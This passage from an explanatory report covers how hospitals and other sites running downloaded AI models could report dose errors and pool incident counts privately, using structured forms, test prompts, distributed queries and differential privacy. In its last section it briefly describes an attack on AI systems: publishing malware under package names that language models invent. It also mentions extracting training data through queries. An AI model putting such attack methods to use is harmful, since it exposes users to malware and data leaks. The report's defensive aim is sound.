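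The estimate is less certain than those weights suggest. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of bad answers, so the improvement comes entirely from that share. They took the share from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations and applied it to every company's chatbots. If other chatbots improved less, or if ordinary conversations differ from the test ones, the label could be wrong.

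For isolated AI, it is useful to separate the number of errors from the number of uses. A hospital could ask how many letters containing doses Model A summarizes each quarter, and how many of those summaries contain a wrong dose. Nobody outside the hospital can estimate either number, because the developer of a downloaded model has no user figures to publish, as OpenAI did. The hospital can count its letters exactly and estimate the number of wrong doses by checking a sample. If 50 hospitals sent in both figures, analysts could calculate actual error rates and would no longer need the PRR for that task.

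### Treating AI harms like an epidemic

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from disease control, where officials must often act on incomplete counts. It sorts each type of AI harm into one of six phases: no known cases, rare, rapidly expanding, common and uncontrolled, common but controlled, and rare because controlled. Each phase suggests a different response, from watching for early cases to audits and mandatory reports.

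The researchers tested whether public incident data could identify the phase, using 75 self-driving car incidents from the AI Incident Database. They could compare the database with a nearly complete record because California makes companies report every collision during testing and the miles they drive. The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. Statistical rules applied to the two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This is a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Incidents were also recorded an average of 170 days late.

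Public data on models inside closed networks would surely be even worse than the data on self-driving cars, which operate on public streets where journalists can see them crash.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. They identified the main shifts in California, such as the arrival and departure of the company Cruise, from the incident reports and their own knowledge of the industry. They did so in hindsight, so this is weak evidence that a panel could spot such shifts as they happen.

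Their second case covers 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. After adjusting for news attention and the spread of the tools, they found that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. They measured the spread by how many people had bookmarked the tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is at best a rough measure of how much the tools are used. Their six-phase rules put recent deepfakes under "common but controlled", but they judged the phase to be "uncontrolled" because they saw no evidence that outside action had reduced the risk at a structural level.

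When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its self-driving program at once. Nobody could suspend deepfake software in the same way, because people had already copied it thousands of times and no authority can recall the copies. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model with a dosing fault cannot be recalled either. But its users are hospitals rather than anonymous forgers, and most would stop using it for doses if a warning reached them.

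### Who would take the drug company's place?

Drug safety monitoring depends heavily on the company that sells the drug. The company collects reports, investigates them, tells regulators, changes the label and, if necessary, stops sales. It does this because it earns money from the drug and could lose the drug's approval. The developer of a free model may earn nothing from a hospital's copy, has no approval to lose and may be in another country.

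Doctors and patients can also report a drug's side effects directly to the authorities, and a pool of AI incident reports could likewise receive reports without a developer's help. An intermediary could investigate many of these reports by downloading the same model. It would need outside funding, though, because drug companies pay for their monitoring out of sales, and a model that is free to download doesn't bring in that revenue.

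The website that distributes the model is the obvious candidate to send warnings. Hugging Face could put a notice on the model's page and message the accounts that downloaded it. This would miss copies passed on by USB drive, but it would reach far more sites than the developer can. Ansari describes similar proposals to use cloud companies as record-keepers, which wouldn't help with models that run outside those companies' servers.

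Under US drug law, the 15-day reporting duty also applies to any manufacturer, packer or distributor named on the label, though these businesses can instead send serious reports to the company that holds the approval within five days. An AI law could give the same duty to anyone who sells a product built on an open-weight model, who would send reports to the intermediary. Such a vendor has customers, income and a support desk, so it resembles a drug company much more closely than the model's developer does.

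A hospital that downloads the weights and builds its own tool has no such vendor, so it would have to report its own cases, count its own uses and read the warnings itself. The developer would only have to respond when the intermediary confirms a fault, saying which other versions have it and whether a fix is coming. Many developers might agree to this voluntarily because they would have so little to do. But if a developer had abandoned the model, the sites would have only the warning and any workaround the intermediary had found.

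## Reporting a failure without disclosing the data behind it

A hospital that builds its own tool from a downloaded model has to report its own cases, but the clearest evidence of a fault is often a patient's letter, which the hospital can't send out. It has four main ways to report the fault without disclosing the letter, listed from simplest to most technical.

| Method | What leaves the site | What it reveals | What it loses |
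|---|---|---|---|
| Short structured report | A form with about a dozen fields | That some site had this error with this model | The exact input, so others may be unable to reproduce the error |
| Synthetic test prompt | An invented input that triggers the error, with the model fingerprint | A weakness of the model and the kind of document the site handles | Errors that depend on local training or local documents |
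| Distributed query | Totals from a program that the site runs on its own records | The site's totals | The individual cases |
| Secure aggregation with noise | A scrambled number that means something only when added to other sites' numbers | An approximate total for all sites | Which sites had the error |

A hospital can write a report or a test prompt on its own, but many sites must agree on a common system before they can run queries or pool totals.

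### A short report, before and after

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, aim to publish a standard for AI incident reports in October 2027. Garris explains in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the working draft covers near misses and has 36 fields, the largest group of which describes the harm. The draft does not specify who should report or to whom.

Few nurses will fill in 36 fields at the end of a shift, so the table below uses 13, which should be enough to find a shared defect. It shows an invented case, first as the hospital would record it and then as the hospital could release it.

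| Field | Hospital's own record | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Rosa Lindqvist, pharmacist, extension 4417 | Code 7K42 |
| Site | Millbrook County Hospital | A US hospital |
| Date | October 14, 2026, 3:42 p.m. | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Model | Fingerprint beginning 9f3a, not retrained | The same, with the full fingerprint |
| Settings | Randomness 0.2, hospital instructions version 14 | Randomness 0.2, short instruction to summarize |
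| Task | Summarizing a neurologist's referral letter | Summarizing a referral letter |
| Input | Scanned letter about a 58-year-old woman with a rare muscle disease; doses in the third column of a table | Scanned letter; doses in the third column of a table |
| Correct answer | Clonazepam 0.5 mg | 0.5 mg |
| Model's answer | Clonazepam 5 mg | 5 mg |
| Outcome | Two nights in intensive care, then full recovery | Serious temporary harm |
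| How staff noticed | Night nurse could not wake the patient | Patient's symptoms |
| Use that month | 5,013 letters | About 5,000 letters |
| Workaround | Pharmacist checks every dose against the letter | The same |

This patient could still have been identified if only the names had been deleted. Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, which governs the FDA's drug safety network, lists 16 kinds of direct identifier that sites withhold, including names, phone numbers and medical record numbers. The list omits town, diagnosis and date of treatment. If a disease affects one person in a million, a county of 800,000 probably has about one patient with it, and her neighbors may well know who she is. The released version therefore leaves out the disease, the county and the exact day.

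Each deletion removes information that could help explain the failure. Without the exact time, nobody can tell whether a nurse and a pharmacist reported the same overdose, so the trusted intermediary may need the time even if it never publishes it. Removing the drug's name could hide a fault that affects only that drug. The intermediary could keep the name confidential until several hospitals have reported the same drug, and then publish it.

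Staff will also have to guess at some answers. Sidhu and colleagues mention a system in which reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The same options would suit the settings and the number of uses, because a wrong figure that looks exact can mislead an analyst more than a blank. Some facts will emerge only after the report is filed, and CSET recommends an independent agency to look for them.

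### A test prompt that other sites can run

Another hospital may read this report, try a letter of its own and see nothing wrong. It is more likely to find the fault if the first hospital supplies an invented letter that triggers it.

To make one, an engineer copies the layout of the real letter, fills it with an invented patient and runs it on the closed network. If the dose still changes, the engineer removes one element at a time, such as the letterhead or a paragraph of medical history, and runs the letter again. The shortest version that still triggers the error is the most useful, because it shows that the table is probably the cause and has the fewest places where a real detail could remain.

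The engineer then releases the invented letter with the fingerprint, the settings, the right answer and the number of runs that went wrong. A second site checks that its fingerprint matches, then runs the letter many times under the same settings, because most models generate text partly at random. If the error appears in 5% of runs, ten runs have a 40% chance of showing it (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while 100 runs have a 99.4% chance. Even 100 clean runs don't prove that the second site is safe, because different chips or software can round numbers differently and change a borderline answer.

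The method can fail if a site has trained the model locally, because local training changes the fingerprint and may have created the error, removed it or made it more common. It can also fail if the answer depends on local documents. If a model took the wrong dose from a hospital's own protocol, another site with a different protocol will get a different answer to the same prompt.

The engineer can usually tell which explanation is right by running the invented letter on a fresh copy of the original model, with the document search turned off. If the error persists, other sites with those weights probably have it too. If it disappears, the engineer can restore the document search and the local training one at a time. The engineer can still share a fault in a retrieved document by pasting an invented version of that document into the prompt. But if the search picks the wrong document out of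 50,000, nobody can reproduce the error without a similar collection.

A person, or a model that never trained on the hospital's records, should write the invented letter. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) cites researchers who recovered more than 10,000 examples of ChatGPT's training data for $200 in query costs. A model trained on patient letters could likewise include a real patient's details in a supposedly invented one.

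### How the FDA questions records it never holds

Test prompts show that a fault exists, but an investigator needs counts from real records to learn how often it causes errors in daily work. A distributed query can provide these counts without disclosing the records, because each institution runs the query on its own data and returns only totals. The best-known example is Sentinel, which the FDA uses to study the safety of drugs already on sale.

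FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* and Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describe how a query works:

1. Insurers and other health organizations, called data partners, convert their own records into a shared format.
2. The FDA and the Sentinel Operations Center turn a safety question into a study design.
3. The center writes one program and sends it to the partners.
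4. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall and returns the results without direct identifiers.
5. The center combines the results into a report for the FDA.

In Sentinel, the FDA normally sees the total and a figure for each partner, without the partner's name. When totals can't answer a question, partners sometimes send records about individuals with direct identifiers removed. Sentinel is therefore slightly less private than the usual description of a distributed query suggests.

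The Sentinel Initiative reported that the network held 541.5 million patient identifiers in October 2025, though people who change insurers can have more than one. The network was adding new records for about 138.7 million members. The FDA has counted 784 analyses completed since 2016, which contributed to 12 labeling changes, one product withdrawal and other decisions.

In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behavior among people taking GLP-1 drugs, a group of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes Wegovy. FDA (2026) describes a Sentinel study of these drugs that covered 2,243,138 people with type 2 diabetes at ten data partners. About half of the people had started a GLP-1 drug and half an SGLT2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes drug.

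The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* gives adjusted rates of 1.13 cases of self-harm per 1,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 on SGLT2 inhibitors. The estimated risk was 7% lower on GLP-1 drugs, with a 95% interval from 19% lower to 8% higher. In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from three weight-loss products.

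Sentinel alone could not have settled the matter. The main comparison covered people with diabetes, while the warning was on products for weight loss, and insurance claims record self-harm only when someone receives treatment for it. The FDA also relied on a pooled analysis of 91 trials. Still, the study answered a question that voluntary reports had raised but could not resolve. A single case can prompt such a study. After one published report of dangerously low blood sugar in an infant on a beta-blocker, the FDA used Sentinel to study these drugs in children and later approved a new warning for the whole class.

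### A query for wrong doses

An intermediary could send hospitals a program that compares each dose in an AI summary with the doses in the original letter. Each hospital would return three figures for each model fingerprint: the number of summaries containing doses, the number with a mismatch, and the number of mismatches that staff had already reported. Unlike a reporting form, the program could find errors that nobody had noticed.

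The program would raise some false alarms, such as when a summary correctly converts 500 micrograms to 0.5 mg or quotes a dose that the doctor changed later in the letter. Staff would therefore have to check a sample of mismatches. At any hospital that deletes its logs after 30 days, the program would need to run at least monthly. It also wouldn't help much with a missing allergy, because summaries are supposed to leave things out.

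The bigger obstacle is that hospitals don't store AI logs in a common format. Sentinel's partners converted their records before anyone could query them, and the conversion did not add facts the records lacked. According to FDA minutes, limits in insurance data and gaps in methods explain most cases in which Sentinel's main system could not study a safety concern. An AI logging standard would have to include the fingerprint and a link to the source document from the start.

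Hospitals will also want to know what an outside program does before they run it on patient records. Sentinel publishes its standard programs, and an AI scheme should do the same so that each site's security staff can read the code.

### Getting totals across an air gap

A fully air-gapped site can't answer a live query because it has no outside network connection. Staff have to bring the program in by the same route as a model update and run it there. Someone with authority to release data then checks the output, and an employee carries the approved file out. An outward-facing data diode could send the file out instead, but someone would still have to check the output first.

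A fixed table of totals makes that check much easier, since a reviewer can read 20 numbers in a few minutes but might need a week to read a month of chat logs. Releasing one batch a quarter would keep the work manageable, but an error would wait an average of six weeks before anyone outside could count it, and each follow-up question could take another quarter. In the earlier example, the 200 sites would have about 30 more harms in those six weeks. Urgent faults should therefore go out as short reports as soon as someone finds them.

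### Adding up counts that nobody may see

Even a total with no other details can expose a patient's identity. If a hospital reports one wrong dose for October, a local journalist may be able to work out who received it. Secure aggregation lets sites compute a joint total without showing their own counts to anyone.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 0, 1 and 0 wrong doses. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its count and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 37, A and C on 52, and B and C on 18.

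- Hospital A sends 0 + 37 + 52 = 89.
- Hospital B sends 1 − 37 + 18 = −18.
- Hospital C sends 0 − 52 − 18 = −70.

The three numbers add up to 1, the true total, because every random number cancels out. Real systems draw the random numbers from a huge range, so that a masked count reveals nothing about the real one. They also include ways to recover if a site drops out halfway.

The total can still leak information. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) warns that secure aggregation does not fully protect against a knowledgeable adversary. If the total is 20 with Millbrook in the pool and 19 without it, anyone who sees both totals learns Millbrook's count. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise, so that the published total would have been about equally likely with or without any one event.

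The setting ε (epsilon) determines how much protection the noise gives. For any possible published total *t*:

P(*t*, with the event) ≤ e^ε × P(*t*, without the event)

The inequality must also hold the other way round. One event changes a count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1 gives ε = 1 ÷ 1 = 1. This distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls away on both sides. With ε = 1, no total can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely with the event as without it. Someone who thought a particular overdose was as likely to be in the count as not could become at most 73% sure either way.

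Where the sites add the noise greatly affects how accurate the total is. Laplace noise of scale 1 has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. If each of the 200 sites in the earlier example adds its own noise, the variances add up to 200 × 2 = 400, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √400 = 20. That is as large as the 20 harms that analysts hope to detect.

| | Every site adds its own noise | Noise added once to the secure total |
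|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise in one month | 20 | 1.4 |
| Chance that noise alone reaches 20 when there are no harms | About 16% | About 1 in a billion |
| Months until the expected total is three times the noise | 9 | 1 |

With separate noise, analysts would need nine months to be fairly confident of the defect, which would have caused about 180 harms by then. They could see it in the first month if noise were added once. The monthly number of harms would vary by about 4.5 (√20) through chance alone, so noise of 1.4 would hardly matter.

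*Infinitely Divisible Noise in the Low Privacy Regime* (2021) explains that when each participating site adds its own noise, the error grows with the square root of the number of sites, while the error from noise added once stays constant.

The sites can get the smaller error without trusting anyone to add the noise. Each site adds a small random share, chosen so that all 200 shares together behave like one draw of Laplace noise, and secure aggregation hides everything except the sum. In the example, each share has a standard deviation of only 0.1, far too little to hide a site's count if the cryptography fails. Dishonest sites could also weaken the protection by pooling their shares and subtracting them. If 100 sites did this, the remaining noise would have a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 1.4.

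Some newer designs avoid the choice between heavy noise and secure aggregation. Pathegama, Avasarala and colleagues (2026), in *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost*, show that sites can come arbitrarily close to the smaller error by coordinating their noise. *Differentially Private Aggregation in the Shuffle Model* (2021) describes a method that gets nearly the same accuracy by shuffling short messages so that nobody knows who sent which. This method may suit air-gapped sites better because each needs to send little more than one message. However, the result holds only with enough participants, and 200 may be too few.

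An ε of 1 here protects only a single event. For a hospital with three wrong doses in a month, the factor of 2.7 becomes e³, or about 20, so the total could reveal much more about whether that hospital had a problem. To protect a group of up to five events equally well, the sites would need noise of scale 5, with a standard deviation of about 7. They could still detect 20 harms a month despite this noise, though less clearly. A patient who suffers errors in several months also gets weaker protection than one who suffers a single error.

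Vendors don't always make such limits clear. NIST, the US standards agency, says a lack of standards has made differential privacy harder to adopt, although technology companies and the Census Bureau already use it. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) offers guidance on judging vendors' claims. A hospital should at least ask what the value of ε is and whether the guarantee protects an event, a patient or the whole site.

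Hospitals that already trust an intermediary with confidential reports may not need this cryptography. The intermediary could collect the counts, add the noise itself and publish an equally accurate total. Secure aggregation makes more sense for competing banks or defense contractors, which may not want any outside body to see their figures.

### When harmless details add up

Many health agencies protect patients by withholding small counts. US Medicare's rule, for example, prohibits publishing counts from 1 to 10. If that rule were applied to each site separately, it would hide nearly all the evidence of a rare AI defect, because a site with any harm in a month usually has just one. The total of 20 harms across all 200 sites could still be published. Intermediaries should therefore pool counts before deciding what to suppress, and avoid publishing overlapping totals that someone could subtract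 to recover a small count.

Removing names does little to protect a hospital in legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The patient's lawyers don't need the released report, because they can ask the hospital for its own record. They may also ask the intermediary to identify the sender of report 7K42, but if the intermediary keeps only the code, it has no name to give them.

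People disagree about whether reporting makes lawsuits more likely. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes a critic, Thierer, who says reporting could open companies to litigation. It also quotes Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, who says a well-designed system reduces the risk because companies in court have to show they acted reasonably. Jeanmarie's argument is convincing only for a site that acts on the fault after reporting it.

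A voluntary report can also have legal effects that its author did not intend. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting duties. For example, a bank's note to an intermediary could help prove when the bank became aware of a serious incident, and so when its reporting deadline under the EU's AI Act began. The bank's lawyers should check for such duties before it sends the note, but quickly enough that the warning is still useful.

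In defense, several unclassified reports can together reveal a secret that none of them contains. Suppose the aircraft contractor in the earlier example reports that its model misreads torque tables for a type of transport aircraft. A later report shows that monthly use has risen from 5,000 questions to 15,000, and a third mentions cold-weather maintenance tables. A foreign analyst who connects the three might conclude that the Air Force is preparing those aircraft for Arctic operations. US classification rules allow officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something sensitive.

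A reviewer who checks one report at a time will miss what several reports reveal together. The reviewer needs a list of everything the program has already released, and someone with clearance at the intermediary would have to look for revealing combinations across programs. Pooling the sites' figures also helps. An extra 10,000 questions would triple one site's figure but raise the total for all 200 sites by only 1%, which ordinary variation would probably hide. Noise designed to protect a single event would not hide a change that large in one site's own figure.

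### AI incident exchanges in operation

MITRE, the nonprofit that also runs ASIAS for airlines, opened an exchange called AI Incident Sharing in the fall of 2024. Trusted contributors can send and receive protected, anonymized reports. MITRE (2024) says the exchange covers "attacks or accidents", so the misplaced decimal point could in principle qualify.

The design of MITRE's AI incident-sharing initiative is better suited to attacks. Colter and colleagues explain that reports build on STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats, and that useful details include the affected system, its users, the attacker and how the incident was detected. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), MITRE's Christina Liaghati says the initiative should help meet the need for data on how AI systems are being "attacked in the wild".

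Several of MITRE's partners on the project come from the industries that run isolated models. They include the hospital company HCA Healthcare, the banks JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, the defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, and FS-ISAC, which banks use to share warnings about attacks. None of the named partners is a law firm.

It is hard to tell how much anyone uses the exchange. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the wider project behind it has helped add more than 20 case studies and more than 45 attack techniques to ATLAS, MITRE's public catalog of attacks on AI systems. The project has also produced a first rapid report on an emerging incident. They don't say how many incidents companies have shared in confidence, and MITRE does not appear to have published that number elsewhere. The case studies are weak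 evidence of use, because ATLAS also draws on public attacks and on exercises in which security staff play the attacker.

ATLAS treats invented answers as something attackers can exploit. For example, an attacker can find names of software packages that a language model tends to make up, then publish malicious software under those names. This framing doesn't fit a hospital whose model invents a dose, because there is no attacker to describe.

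The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, runs a separate information exchange for its members. It covers exploitable weaknesses, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The exchange is not intended for hospitals and banks that run downloaded models, and an ordinary wrong answer would rarely fit these categories.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, presented at a NIST workshop in 2026, still listed a de-identified channel for engineers among its ideas for improvement. MITRE already has a portal and partners in several industries, so extending its exchange to ordinary errors may be easier than starting another. MITRE would need to let reporters leave the attacker field blank, add fields for the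 fingerprint and the number of uses, and publish how many reports it receives.
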